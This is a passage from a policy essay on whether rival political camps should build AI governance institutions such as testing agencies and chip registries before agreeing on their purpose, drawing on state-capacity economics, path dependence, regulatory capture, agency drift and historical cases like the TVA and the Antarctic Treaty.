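The third influence is what Besley and Persson call cohesive political institutions. *Pillars of Prosperity*, Persson's (2011) lectures on their joint work, represents these by a rule that gives the opposition a fixed share, θ, of any money the government hands out. The share lies between zero and one half, and is higher where checks on the executive are strong or minorities are well represented. In the formula, 1 − γ becomes (1 − θ)(1 − γ) + θγ, because the incumbent gets the larger share if it stays in power and the smaller one if it loses.

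If the opposition is guaranteed a quarter, the incumbent with an 80 per cent chance of losing values future revenue at 1.16 instead of 0.92, so it now invests. If the opposition is guaranteed half, the incumbent no longer cares who wins. But for an incumbent with only a 10 per cent chance of losing, guaranteeing the opposition a quarter lowers the value from 2.04 to 1.72. Safeguards can therefore persuade a camp to help build a tool even if it expects to lose control of it. But the camp drafting the law often expects to keep control, which gives it a reason to resist safeguards.

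### Three kinds of state

Besley, Ilzetzki and Persson (2013), in *Weak states and steady states*, extended the theory to the long run and found that a country ends up as one of three kinds of state. In a *common-interest state*, public money goes to public goods because institutions are cohesive enough that no group gains much by diverting it. In a *redistributive state*, there are few checks on the ruling group but it expects to stay in power, so it builds a great deal of capacity and spends the surplus on its own members. In a *weak state*, there are also few checks but power changes hands often, so nobody builds much capacity.

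In their 2010 draft, if power does shift in a redistributive state, the new rulers are happy to keep the capacity they inherit because they can now use it for themselves. The draft also explains why a weak state stays weak. Both groups would be better off if they built more capacity and restricted its use, but neither can commit to keeping the restriction once it is in power. The same inability to commit stops camp B from buying camp A's support.

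A country may therefore fail to build a useful AI agency even though every camp would benefit from it and is acting sensibly. People who urge the camps to build now are right that something valuable is being lost. But asking the camps to put aside their differences doesn't solve the problem, because each fears what the others will do once they no longer need to cooperate. Solving it would take a limit on whoever controls the agency that lasts longer than the agreement itself.

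Governments may also build too much AI capacity. Besley and Persson show that an incumbent can invest more than is best for the country as a whole when it expects large gains from redistributing to its own group. A government eager to build AI capacity may be preparing for a common danger, or it may simply expect to be the one using that capacity.

### How good is the evidence?

Besley and Persson tested the theory by comparing countries. To gauge how much a country's people had once needed a common defence, they used the share of years it had spent in foreign wars between 1816, or independence if later, and 1975. For institutions, they used the share of years since 1800 in which it had been a democracy, and a parliamentary one in particular. They then looked at eight measures of what the state could do more recently, four on taxation, such as income tax as a share of the economy, and four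 on the law, such as how well a country protected investors.

Countries with more years of war in their past scored higher on all eight measures except investor protection. A history of parliamentary democracy was also associated with higher scores on several measures. The history of taxation fits the link with war. Britain introduced its first income tax to pay for war with France, and the United States first taxed incomes during its Civil War.

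This evidence doesn't establish that common interests cause governments to build capacity, and Besley and Persson don't claim that it does. States that were already good at raising money may have fought more wars. Countries that fought and lost may no longer exist, and so be missing from the data. The link with war also weakens when they compare countries only with others in the same region, which suggests that much of it comes from the difference between Western Europe and regions such as Africa.

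The theory's most important prediction for AI, that people hold back from building when they expect to lose power, is also the part with the least support. In 2009 Besley and Persson knew of no systematic evidence on it and offered one historical case, England after the revolution of 1688. The Whig party dominated Parliament from 1715 to 1759, and taxes rose over that period from 16 to 20 per cent of national income. A party that expected to stay in office did build, but one country in one century can't rule out other explanations, including the wars Britain was fighting.

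In the ten-year update of *Pillars of Prosperity*, Besley, Persson and Dann (2021) let a computer sort 67 countries into groups using data on income, three aspects of state capacity, civil war and political repression. For 1990, 2000 and 2016 alike, it found three groups, which broadly matched the three kinds of state. Only eight countries changed group between 1990 and 2016, and only Malta moved into the common-interest group. This is decent evidence that the types exist and last, but it is little evidence of what produces them. The countries were sorted by results such as income and violence, with no direct data on how secure their rulers felt, and Besley and colleagues did not try to identify causes.

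The United States was in the common-interest group in all three years, but that doesn't settle the matter for American AI policy, because the label describes how a whole state performs over decades. A country can spend most of its budget on things everybody wants and still have one agency that each party uses against the other.

The problem is also harder in AI policy than in tax because some AI policy goals can't be divided. A testing agency could split its budget between risks to civil rights and biological weapons, but a government can't give the restraint camp a quarter of a worldwide halt the way it can give its opponents a quarter of tax revenue. For goals like a halt, the guaranteed share has no obvious equivalent.

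Capacity can also change the contest for power. The basic model treats the chance of losing office as fixed. Later in the same paper, Besley and Persson let each group spend money on soldiers, and find that the groups have more reason to fight when the winner will control more revenue. In a democracy, the equivalent would be lobbying and campaign spending. A chip registry that could shut down any AI company would be well worth capturing, so each camp would spend more to control it, and that spending would use up some of what they hoped to gain from building it.

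### The extinction debate

Philosophers and others who study the very long-term future have had nearly the same argument about human survival. Some aren't sure whether humanity's future will be good on balance, since it might contain enormous suffering. A common reply is that people should prevent extinction anyway, because our descendants will know more than we do. If they conclude that spreading through space would do more harm than good, they can decide not to, whereas extinction would permanently remove that choice.

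*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects objections to this. Its central point is that people in a terrible future probably wouldn't have the power or the wish to fix it, because if they had, the future would not have become so terrible. It also quotes Lukas Gloor, who adds that a future run by careful, open-minded altruists would already have avoided most of the bad outcomes, and that the worst suffering is more likely to come from events that pass a point of no return while compassionate people have no control. Anthony DiGiovanni, also quoted, says this could happen if AI systems permanently take power from humans or if space settlements are too far apart to coordinate.

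Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, set out the conditions for the option to have value. Future decision-makers must make a better choice than people could make today, which requires good values and a better understanding of the facts. They must also be willing to act against strong economic incentives, and be coordinated enough that no one settles space without the others' consent. They need to pass a threshold on all of these, so a little progress on each isn't enough. Brauner and Grosse-Holz favour preventing extinction, but mainly for reasons other than this option.

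They still think the option has some value. The values of future people, they think, will probably overlap to some extent with those we would hold after careful reflection, and where they do, it makes sense to let better-informed people decide. In their model, the value of the future has a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, in arbitrary units, and the option adds 0.07. Gloor also accepts that option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, though not overwhelmingly so.

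A reader's comment under the essay identifies the root of the disagreement. The reader writes that the argument for keeping options open works best when the options are one's own, and that humanity as a whole might choose the opposite of what any one person would. Supporters of AI capacity often write that it lets "us" or "society" decide later, but a particular official will decide, and the camps disagree about which officials they would trust.

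The critics' point applies fairly directly to AI governance. A careful government would use a testing agency well, but it would probably have managed well enough without one. The agency's builders would most regret their work if a reckless or vindictive government took it over. So a camp that imagines only a sensible successor will overestimate the option's value.

One important difference is that nobody can reverse extinction, but a country that fails to build a testing agency this year can build one later if it accepts the delay. That makes the option of building now less valuable than the option of surviving. On the other hand, voters can remove a bad government, and its successor may put the agency to better use, whereas there is no such second chance if the future permanently escapes humane control.

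The values at stake differ too. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that if future decision-makers don't share our values, they will more likely be indifferent to them than opposed, because there are so many other things they could want. But political camps often formed in opposition to one another, so what one wants may be exactly what another fears. Whether a rival is indifferent or opposed makes a large difference to the calculation. If B's use of the tool did A no harm, A would gain at least 2 by building it, even with no chance of control. If the harm were less than about 2.9, instead of 8, A would still gain something. A camp therefore needs its rivals to leave its most important interests alone, but not to share its goals.

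### Would the agreement survive a change of power?

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls drew a useful distinction between two kinds of agreement among people with different beliefs. A *modus vivendi* is like a treaty between hostile states. Each side keeps to it because breaking it would currently harm its own interests, and each would pursue its own goals at the other's expense if the balance of power changed. In an *overlapping consensus*, people accept the same political principles for moral reasons that come from their own differing beliefs. They go on accepting those principles even if their side becomes strong enough to ignore them.

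Rawls's example of a modus vivendi was religious toleration in the sixteenth century. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They tolerated each other where neither could win, and toleration was in danger wherever one side became dominant.

This suggests a test for a shared AI tool: what would each camp do if it no longer needed the others? The test should cover the limits on the tool as well as the tool itself. A camp that comes to power will usually be glad to keep a testing agency or a register of chips, just as the new rulers of a redistributive state keep the tax system. It may be less willing to keep the rule that stops it from using the register against its critics.

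By this test, whistleblower protection does fairly well. People who want restraint and people who want dispersed power would both have reasons to protect employees who reveal wrongdoing even if their own side governed, although any government may find such employees inconvenient. An agreement on chip controls looks more like a treaty between hostile states. The restraint camp wants the controls so that China can take part in auditing the chips, but those who put the national lead first would have no reason to allow that if they were secure in power.

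Some people in the AI debate hold principles of the kind Rawls had in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, argue that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and this would apply even to a government they agreed with. But principle alone is harder to rely on when the stakes seem higher. People convinced that superintelligence will probably kill everyone may think such a principle is a poor reason to hold back once they have the power to act.

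Rawls argued that people who first accept liberal institutions reluctantly, as a modus vivendi or truce, may come to value them and to trust one another as they see them work. This is probably the best hope for camps that build a tool before they agree on its purpose. A testing agency that treated friends and enemies alike for ten years might win support from people who had only tolerated it at first. But such trust takes time, and most of the camps expect AI to change the world quickly. The first serious change of power could easily come before they had any record to judge by.

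### What a crisis changes

The calculation so far assumes that everybody benefits equally when the danger comes, whoever is in charge. Besley and Persson make a similar assumption. In their model, any government spends its revenue on defence when the country needs defending, and the arrival of a threat doesn't affect who governs. This simplification is reasonable for an invasion but may be a poor one for AI, because the camps disagree about what the danger is.

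An AI-assisted attack on the power grid by a foreign state would strengthen people who want the United States to stay ahead in AI. If an American company lost control of one of its models, people who want a slowdown would gain influence. The two events could therefore put different officials in charge of the same register of chips. Officials who want to stay ahead might use it to cut off a rival country and speed up work at home, while those who want a slowdown might use it to find and halt the largest training runs. In either case, control might move from the technical staff who ran the agency before the crisis to the president's advisers or the armed forces, who had no part in the original bargain.

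Suppose the loss is still 8, but in the emergency the tool is worth 10 to camp A if A directs the response and only 2 if B does. With an even chance of control throughout, A's expected net value falls from 1.3 to 0.1. If the emergency favours B, so that A has only a one-in-five chance of directing the response, the value is −0.62. A would then do better not to build the tool, even though A still has an even chance of controlling it in normal times and the danger is just as likely as before.

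## How do institutions acquire purposes their founders did not choose?

The calculations so far assumed that whoever controls a tool can use it as they please. But real agencies have habits, allies and legal duties that outlast elections, and these can push an agency towards ends that neither its founders nor its current controller chose.

Groups with opposed goals have built agencies together before. *From classical to progressive liberalism* points out that classical liberals and progressive liberals in the United States both supported agencies of experts, for seemingly opposite ends. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen call deals in which people agree on an institution but differ on its goals "ambiguous compromises". They argue that such compromises are always vulnerable because they rest on a balance of power that may shift.

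### Why reversal gets more expensive

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) illustrates path dependence, the growing difficulty of changing course, with a large urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The final mix could be almost anything, but the early draws largely determine it. The first draw raises one colour's share from a half to two thirds, while the hundredth changes the shares by less than one percentage point. The colour drawn first ends up in the majority about three times in four.

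The economist Brian Arthur identified four conditions that make technologies behave like the urn, and Douglass North, another economist, applied them to institutions. A government register of advanced AI chips would probably meet all four:

- **Set-up costs.** Once the government has paid for the register, extending it is cheaper than starting another system.
- **Learning.** Inspectors get better at using it.
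- **Coordination.** Chipmakers and cloud companies design their own records to match, so each of them would have to change if the register did.
- **Expectations.** Companies that expect the register to last invest in complying with it, which helps to make it last.

These conditions make the register hard to abolish or replace, but they hardly affect an official who keeps it and searches it for something new.

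Pierson argues that politics is even more prone to path dependence than economics. A company with a bad product loses customers to its rivals, but a public agency seldom has rivals. People in authority can also use their power to change the rules in their own favour, so a small advantage may grow. And politicians who change course bear the political burden now, while their successors get the benefit. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, refused to spend political capital on the long-term finances of Social Security, the American state pension, because he considered them "some other guy's problem".

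As evidence that organisations last, Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population, or half that for single-sex groups. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that size for at least five decades. These figures don't show why they lasted. Some may have survived because people still wanted what they offered, and the study left out associations that never grew large. Pierson also mentions the British government's move to the metric system as an exception to path dependence. Markets could hardly have made that change, but he thinks it was easy for the government because the main difficulty was getting everyone to switch at once.

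Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the future*, applied these ideas to AI before most of today's AI agencies existed. She warned that new institutions would be hard to change once established, and that governments tend to respond to unexpected events with the institutions they already have, because that can be quicker than building new ones. If she is right, governments are most likely to give existing institutions new purposes during a crisis.

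### Constituencies

An institution's constituency is the people and organisations that benefit from it and defend it. Some of them may not exist until the institution does. If a law requires independent audits of frontier models, firms will start up to perform them and hire people who train for the work. These firms will have a reason to lobby for more audits, whether or not more audits would make AI safer. North made the general point that people invest in the skills their institutions reward, even when the rewarded activity is piracy.

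Former opponents can join a constituency too. In the late nineteenth century, German trade unions opposed the country's system of firm-based vocational training. As more workers who had qualified through it joined the unions, the unions came to want to keep the system and control it. Mahoney and Thelen consider this a case of new supporters strengthening an institution. It's an encouraging precedent for camps that distrust each other, although the unions took decades to change their minds.

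Constituencies also have more patience than politicians. Shepsle (1999), in *The political economy of state reform*, observes that an elected official may look no further than the next election, but the unions, farm groups and companies whose support the official needs will still be there afterwards. He thinks this is useful because it makes politicians give more weight to the future. But it also means a company can wait for a friendlier government, while a campaign that depends on a temporary surge of public worry about AI may not be able to.

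### Capture

Capture happens when an agency's constituency consists of the companies it is supposed to regulate. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971. In his model, established companies support strict rules, such as licensing requirements, because the rules keep new competitors out. Later scholars widened the term to include cases where companies persuade the government to regulate too little.

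Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, studied capture in American policy on general-purpose AI. By their definition, an outcome is capture only if it harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Lobbying that leads to a good law doesn't count, and neither does a bad law that companies had nothing to do with. They interviewed 17 policy experts from universities, government and civil society, and sorted the ways companies influence policy into 15 mechanisms. The experts mentioned these four most often:

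| Mechanism | What companies do | Interviews mentioning it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer the discussion towards some problems and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby legislators and take part in formal policymaking | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence what researchers study and which researchers get attention | 10 |
| Information management | Release or withhold information selectively | 9 |

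The experts mainly feared that regulation would be absent or weak, or would favour some goals too heavily. The first two fears are nearly the opposite of Stigler's. The numbers measure how often experts named a mechanism, not how much it changed any policy. Nobody in the sample spoke for the industry, and the interviews took place before California and New York passed their transparency laws.

The proposed remedies for capture include more technical expertise inside government, so the risk of capture is also a reason to build capacity. An agency that can test models itself depends less on what companies choose to tell it. However, many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that make them. Hiring them creates the risk that Wei and colleagues call the revolving door, another of their 15 mechanisms. *Radical Optionality* proposes a reserve corps of private-sector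 experts, which would carry the same risk.

Wei and colleagues did not try to settle which AI policies would count as capture, because people disagree about what the regulation is for. That disagreement is a problem for anyone who wants to build an agency and leave its goals open. Critics can show that a testing agency has neglected a clear duty to warn the public about dangerous models, but if its founders never agreed on a purpose, a company that gains influence over it can say that its own purpose was one of those they had in mind. The study also lists, among possible captured outcomes, an agency with two missions that achieves only one.

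### Two kinds of drift

Officials, like industry, can move an agency away from its founders' aims, because they have preferences of their own and usually know more about their work than legislators do. *A Race for the Regs* calls this "bureaucratic drift", also known as agency drift, and traces the idea to articles by Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast. Once an agency has changed a policy, Congress may be unable to reverse it, because that takes the agreement of both houses and usually the president, any of whom may prefer the new policy. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued that legislators therefore try to control agencies in advance, through procedures that force officials to reveal their plans and hear from affected groups before they act.

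The direction of agency drift is hard to predict. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, finds only mixed evidence for the popular belief that bureaucrats always try to expand their agencies' reach. Some agencies avoid new duties, perhaps because the duties would be controversial or cause conflict with other agencies.

Kenneth Shepsle described a second danger, coalitional drift, in 1992. An agency might obey elected officials perfectly and still abandon its founders' aims, because the coalition that created it has lost power to another.

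Protecting an agency against drift by its own leaders tends to expose it to drift imposed by later politicians, and vice versa. Suppose the founders of an AI testing agency worry that its director will ignore them. They let the president dismiss the director at will and make the agency ask Congress for money every year. The director now pays attention to politicians, but the next president and the next Congress will inherit the same powers. If the founders instead give the director a ten-year term and the agency a guaranteed income, a hostile president will find it harder to redirect the agency. But they will also have little recourse if the director pursues different goals or becomes too close to the companies.

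Which danger founders fear more depends on whether they expect to stay in power. From 1933 to 1946 American lawyers and politicians argued about the procedures that federal agencies should follow. Schwartz's *Comment on "The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act," by McNollgast* summarises a history by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, which holds that the argument was really about the future of the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's economic programmes. While Roosevelt ran the agencies, his supporters had little reason to restrict them, and in 1940 he vetoed a bill that would have done so. By 1946 Roosevelt was dead and the Democrats had reason to fear losing office. Congress then passed the Administrative Procedure Act, which made it slower and harder for any later president to change what the agencies did.

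Partly insulating an agency from elected politicians can serve the public as well as the agency's founders. Stephenson (2008) argues in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy* that elected politicians almost always differ from the majority in one direction or the other, and that moderate insulation brings policy closer to what most people want. Suppose the majority wants a policy of 0, presidents alternate between +4 and −4, and the agency's permanent staff prefer +4. If either the president or the staff have complete control, policy is always 4 away from what the majority wants. If policy is set halfway between the president's position and the staff's, it is 4 away under one president and exactly right under the other, an average distance of 2. This may suit citizens who belong to no camp, but a camp whose goal is +4 would prefer to leave the staff in charge.

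### When opponents help to write the law

The political scientist Terry Moe argued that founders usually don't get to design the agency they want, contrary to the assumption in the discussion of drift. A group that wins a vote to create an agency still has to protect it from future opponents, and it often needs votes from some of its current opponents.

adambrown.info's *Moe the politics of bureaucratic structure* quotes his account of what each side then asks for. The winners try to limit the number and power of political appointees, reduce political oversight and have the agency decide matters through court-like procedures. These steps make it harder to run, and Moe thought the winners would never choose some of them "on technical grounds alone". The opponents want structures "that work against effective performance" and that let politicians get at the agency. The resulting design may suit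 nobody who actually wants the work done.

American workplace safety law shows how an institution can acquire purposes its founders did not choose. Unions wanted the Labor Department to set and enforce safety standards, while business groups and the Nixon administration preferred an independent board. The 1970 law gave standards and inspections to the Labor Department's new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), but it put research in a different department and let employers appeal to a separate commission. An OSHA inspector may therefore need evidence from the other department and the backing of the commission.

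If accelerationists held the deciding votes on an AI testing agency, they might likewise ask for a small staff, a right of appeal that suspends each decision, and a director the president can dismiss. The agency would then be poor at restraining companies but easy for a president to redirect. This seriously weakens the argument that camps should build now and settle the purpose later, because the camp that least wanted the agency may have made it easy to turn against the others.

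But institutions that start weak don't always stay weak. Mahoney and Thelen, drawing on work by Robert Lieberman, recount that Congress deliberately made the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission weak when it created the agency through the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges read the law broadly. Together they produced one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world, which undid much of what opponents thought they had gained by bargaining for a weak agency.

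### Four kinds of gradual change

Mahoney and Thelen try to predict how an institution will change. They ask whether defenders of the existing arrangement can veto changes, and how much discretion the rules leave to the people who interpret and enforce them. Each combination favours a different kind of change:

| Kind of change | What happens | Vetoes | Discretion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
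| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | Weak | Little | Market institutions gradually overtake state control in China |
| Layering | People add new rules beside the old ones | Strong | Little | European conservatives add voluntary pensions to public schemes they can't abolish |
| Drift | Nobody updates the rules as circumstances change | Strong | Wide | Japan's ruling party keeps rural seats as voters move to cities |
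| Conversion | People use the old rules for a new purpose | Weak | Wide | The YMCA turns from a mainly religious mission to broader community work |

Drift here means neglect, not agency drift or coalitional drift. The cost threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have drifted in this sense within months.

Conversion, in which people turn existing rules to new purposes, matters most to camps that have left their goals unsettled. Ambiguous rules make it possible, and people who disagree about goals often write ambiguous laws because clearer ones would split them. In 1982 a Socialist government in France passed the Auroux laws to strengthen the country's weak trade unions by giving workers more say in their workplaces. Employers who disliked unions used the new rules to set up competing forms of representation within each firm, which weakened unions and collective bargaining. Chris Howell,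 whose study Mahoney and Thelen cite, traced this partly to the coalition behind the laws. A minority in it, from an older left-wing tradition, wanted workers to manage their own firms, and the final text mixed different aims. An economic crisis also helped the employers.

By this reasoning, a law that gives employees of AI companies a specific right to report dangers should be fairly hard to turn to a new purpose. A law that lets officials restrict any model they consider a threat to national security would be much easier to redirect, especially if no court or legislature could readily stop them.

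The scheme does not always separate drift from conversion clearly. Mahoney and Thelen classify changes in how vigorously OSHA enforces its rules under different presidents as drift, due to neglect. But a president who appoints a director to relax enforcement is acting deliberately, which looks more like conversion. The strength of vetoes is also hard to measure with a single question, because many people in Washington can block a new law, while far fewer can stop an agency from changing how it applies an old one.

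### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Mahoney and Thelen also cite Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a classic study of what happens when an agency takes in new supporters. The agency, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), grew out of a dam and nitrate plants that the government began building at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, during the First World War to make explosives. After the war, Congress spent more than a decade arguing about whether to sell them or use them for public electricity and fertiliser. In 1933 it created the TVA and gave it the site, along with the much wider task of controlling floods, improving navigation, generating power and developing one of the poorest regions in the country.

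Private power companies fought the new agency's electricity programme, and many people in the valley were suspicious of officials from Washington. The TVA's leaders responded with a doctrine of "grass-roots" administration, under which the agency would work through local institutions wherever it could. Harcourt Morgan, one of its three directors and a former president of the University of Tennessee, arranged for the region's agricultural colleges to run most of the farm programme through their county agents, who already advised farmers on crops and soil.

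These colleges had their own allies and interests. Their agents worked closely with the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby in which better-off farmers had most of the influence. People with ties to the colleges filled the TVA's agricultural department and defended the colleges' views inside the agency. Selznick found that the farm programme came to serve better-off farmers more than tenants and sharecroppers, and that it largely excluded the colleges for Black students.

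Their influence then spread beyond farming. The TVA at first bought wide strips of land around its reservoirs so the public could use the shore. Its agricultural staff objected to taking farmland out of private hands, and the agency began buying much less. It also sided with the colleges against other New Deal agencies, including the Soil Conservation Service, which wanted to work directly with farmers in the valley.

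Selznick called this process *co-optation*, meaning that an organisation brings outsiders into its decision-making to protect itself. Influential farm leaders defended the TVA in Washington, which helped its public power programme survive. In Selznick's view, the agency gave up much of its freedom to choose its agricultural policy in return for that support.

Selznick studied only one agency, and his explanation depends partly on judging people's motives. Morgan believed in the agricultural colleges before he joined the TVA, so he might have given them the farm programme even if the agency had faced no threat. But whatever his motives, the colleges had influence because they had staff in every county when the TVA had few. An AI agency that borrows engineers and computers from the companies it tests would depend on them in a similar way.

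### How can an institution be both rigid and easy to redirect?

Two arguments against deferral seem to contradict each other. Critics say that founders must get institutions right at the start because they are hard to change, but also that a new controller can take over an institution and use it for something else. If an AI agency is rigid, it is hard for a rival to redirect, and if it is easy to redirect, it isn't locked into its founders' early choices.

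Part of the answer is that an institution's tools and powers can be harder to change than the purposes they serve. The chip register's database, legal powers and suppliers may last for decades, while the officials who search it may change their targets in a week. The obstacles that make the register hard to abolish can also protect a new use. Suppose Congress creates the register to enforce export controls, and a later president uses it to watch domestic companies that have criticised him. The founders' allies could pass a bill to forbid this, but the president could veto it and would need only 34 of the 100 senators to sustain the veto.

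In a more hopeful version of this answer, an institution's staff, data and powers persist while its purpose stays open until a constituency forms. Camps that postpone the argument over goals would then have a few years to return to it. The TVA fits this version quite well, because its farm programme took its lasting shape once the colleges and their allies had a stake in it. So does the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, whose alliance with civil rights groups gave it a clearer and stronger mission than Congress had given it.

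OSHA fits this pattern less well. Unions and employers have both had a strong interest in the agency since it began, yet enforcement still changes from one president to the next. One constituency may not be enough to settle an agency's purpose when another is just as strong. The wording of a law can also stay open to interpretation for a long time. The Food and Drug Administration insisted for many years that it had no authority to regulate tobacco, then claimed that it did. Gersen also notes that the Environmental Protection Agency denied having the power to regulate greenhouse gases in a case that reached the Supreme Court in 2007. Both disputes about purpose took place decades after the agency involved began work.

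The first part of the claim, that capacity persists, is also doubtful. *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* lists several American agencies that no longer exist, including the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on new technologies until Congress stopped funding it in 1995, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, whose functions the State Department absorbed in 1999. Records and legal powers may survive such changes, but experts find other jobs. If nobody has a strong reason to defend an agency, it is therefore easy to close as well as open to any purpose.

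Waiting until an agency is secure before arguing about its goals helps the camps that founded it less than it first appears, because an agency becomes secure by acquiring defenders. Those defenders will have their own views about its goals and may not belong to any of the founding camps. The British and American AI institutes both changed their missions within a few years, before either had many defenders outside government and the AI field.

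### When rigidity helps the founders

Founders can benefit from an institution's rigidity if they write their aims into it before they lose power. Moe thought they often intended this, even though it reduced their own influence. Pierson quotes a passage in which Moe wrote that they often "can only shut out their opponents by shutting themselves out too".

Social Security is probably the best-known success. Roosevelt had workers pay contributions towards their own pensions, partly so that populist politicians couldn't expand the scheme recklessly. The populist threat faded, but the design lasted because millions of people felt they had paid for their pensions. The contributions later helped to protect the scheme from conservatives who wanted to cut it. Mahoney and Thelen, who take this account from Alan Jacobs, stress that Roosevelt didn't foresee this.

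Shepsle suggests another safeguard through a parable. An old farmer is tempted to eat his goose that lays golden eggs, since he won't live to enjoy many more of them. But he needs his eldest son's help to kill it, and the son, who will inherit the farm, refuses. Similarly, junior officials who hope to run an agency one day may refuse to help a departing chief ruin it. This works only while the law makes the chief depend on them and they expect to have careers there. Their ambition also gives them a reason to protect the agency's budget and reputation, which they could do while the agency served almost any purpose.

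A law that is hard to change therefore helps a camp most when the camp has put something definite into it. A right for employees to report dangers, or a duty to publish test results, can outlast the people who wanted it and still do roughly what they intended. Camps that defer their disagreement leave the most contested aims out of the law. The first controller or constituency to fill that gap may then gain the protection the founders had hoped to have themselves.

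## When has postponing a dispute about ends worked, and when has it favoured one side?

People who write constitutions often leave disputes to their successors on purpose. Ginsburg and Dixon (2011), in *Deciding not to decide*, searched 981 national constitutions for clauses that mention a subject but leave the rule to a later law. They checked 120 subjects, and 59 per cent of the constitutions left at least one open. Drafters use the technique on important matters too, most often on who qualifies for citizenship.

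### Why drafters leave questions open

Trying to settle some questions right away does more harm than good, because the parties may distrust each other, hold out for better terms or run into a deadline. In Kenya in 2010, church groups campaigned against an entire draft constitution because of its clause on abortion, and many observers feared voters would reject the draft.

Drafters may also postpone a question because they fear getting it wrong. South Africa's drafters worried in 1996 that redistributing land could harm food supplies and exports, so they left most of the details to the legislature. Governments later moved land grants away from poor individuals and towards larger groups and black entrepreneurs, without amending the constitution. Many supporters of land reform disliked the change, which is a common risk when drafters leave decisions to later governments.

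Ginsburg and Dixon found that constitutions with more clauses deferring decisions tended to last longer. Each extra clause was associated with about a 5 per cent lower risk of replacement, after controlling for wealth, democracy, ethnic divisions and several other factors. The correlation is modest, and countries whose politicians trust one another may both defer more and keep their constitutions longer.

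They found no such link for vague wording, although they call their measure of vagueness imperfect. One difference is that the clauses name the body that will decide, normally the legislature, while people faced with vague wording may first have to argue about who should interpret it. Camps that set up an AI agency without agreeing on its purpose, or on who will settle it, are relying on vagueness.

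Deferral can also fail because nobody returns to the question. Afghanistan's 1964 constitution allowed for political parties, but the law to permit them never passed, and Ginsburg and Dixon link this to the legislative deadlock that preceded a coup in 1973. By one observer's count, Brazil's 1988 constitution needed 314 new laws to take full effect, but a fragmented Congress left many of those decisions to presidents, courts and state governments. Iraq's drafters, working to an American deadline, left parliament to decide much of how oil revenue would be shared. Parliament had still not passed a national oil law several years later, and the Kurdish region claimed the authority to pass its own.

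For high-stakes questions, Ginsburg and Dixon therefore suggest interim rules that apply until the legislature acts. Australia's constitution had such rules for federal elections. After one year, Parliament replaced the rules on who could vote. It took seventeen years to replace the rules on voting procedure, but the country could hold elections in the meantime. But an interim rule can give the side that likes it a reason never to negotiate.

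Some parties postpone a dispute because they expect to be stronger later. In 1787 the southern delegates to the American constitutional convention let Congress regulate trade by a simple majority. In return, Congress could not interfere with the slave trade for twenty years. Some historians think the southerners expected population growth in the southwest to give them control of Congress by the time the twenty years were up, but the population grew in the northwest instead.

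Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party made a similar mistake in the 1990s. It thought it would do better in parliamentary elections than in presidential ones, so it pushed for limits on the president. In 2000 it won the presidency and had to govern under them.

Courts put off difficult questions too. Dixon and Issacharoff (2016), in *Living to Fight Another Day*, find that doing so has helped some of the most successful constitutional courts, but they warn that it sometimes only postpones an inevitable conflict. The outcome depends largely on what the parties can do while they wait, and three international agreements differ sharply on this point.

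### The Antarctic Treaty

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. In 1952 Argentine soldiers fired over the heads of a British party unloading supplies. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised nobody's claim but reserved the right to make their own.

Muntean (2025), in *One century of US policy toward Antarctica*, recounts that the United States proposed a joint arrangement in 1948, and that every claimant except Britain and New Zealand immediately rejected it. Ten years later, all the claimants agreed to negotiate. Scientists from rival countries had just worked together on the continent during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme of 1957 and 1958. The United States had also taken up the idea of Julio Escudero, a Chilean, that countries could keep their claims without enforcing them.

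Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. They banned military activity in Antarctica, opened the continent to scientists of every nationality and agreed to make decisions jointly, but they left open who owned the land. Under Article IV of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1961), no country gives up its claim by signing or accepts anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing anyone does in Antarctica can support or weaken a claim. A government therefore can't strengthen its legal case for owning disputed land by building research stations there.

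This rule took away a common reason for racing to occupy territory, because countries could still build but building no longer strengthened their claims. Each country with a vote may also send observers to any station at any time. According to Muntean, countries have carried out more than 60 unannounced inspections. None found a breach of the military ban, although many stations have never been inspected.

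The Antarctic Treaty has no expiry date, so territorial claims stay frozen if talks about ownership never happen. Since 1991 any voting member has been able to demand a review conference. If a reform approved there hasn't taken effect after two years, a country can leave on those grounds by giving two years' notice. Muntean found no country that wanted to change Article IV, and there have been no new claims.

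Both sides of the ownership dispute got something they valued. The claimants kept their claims on paper, while the superpowers got access to the whole continent and kept their right to claim part of it later. Muntean defends the American policy and may be inclined to see it as a success, but the absence of new claims for more than sixty years is hard to dismiss. Some American senators thought their country had given up too much. Opponents complained that the United States should have claimed territory and that the Soviets could not be trusted, but the Senate approved the treaty by 66 votes to 21.

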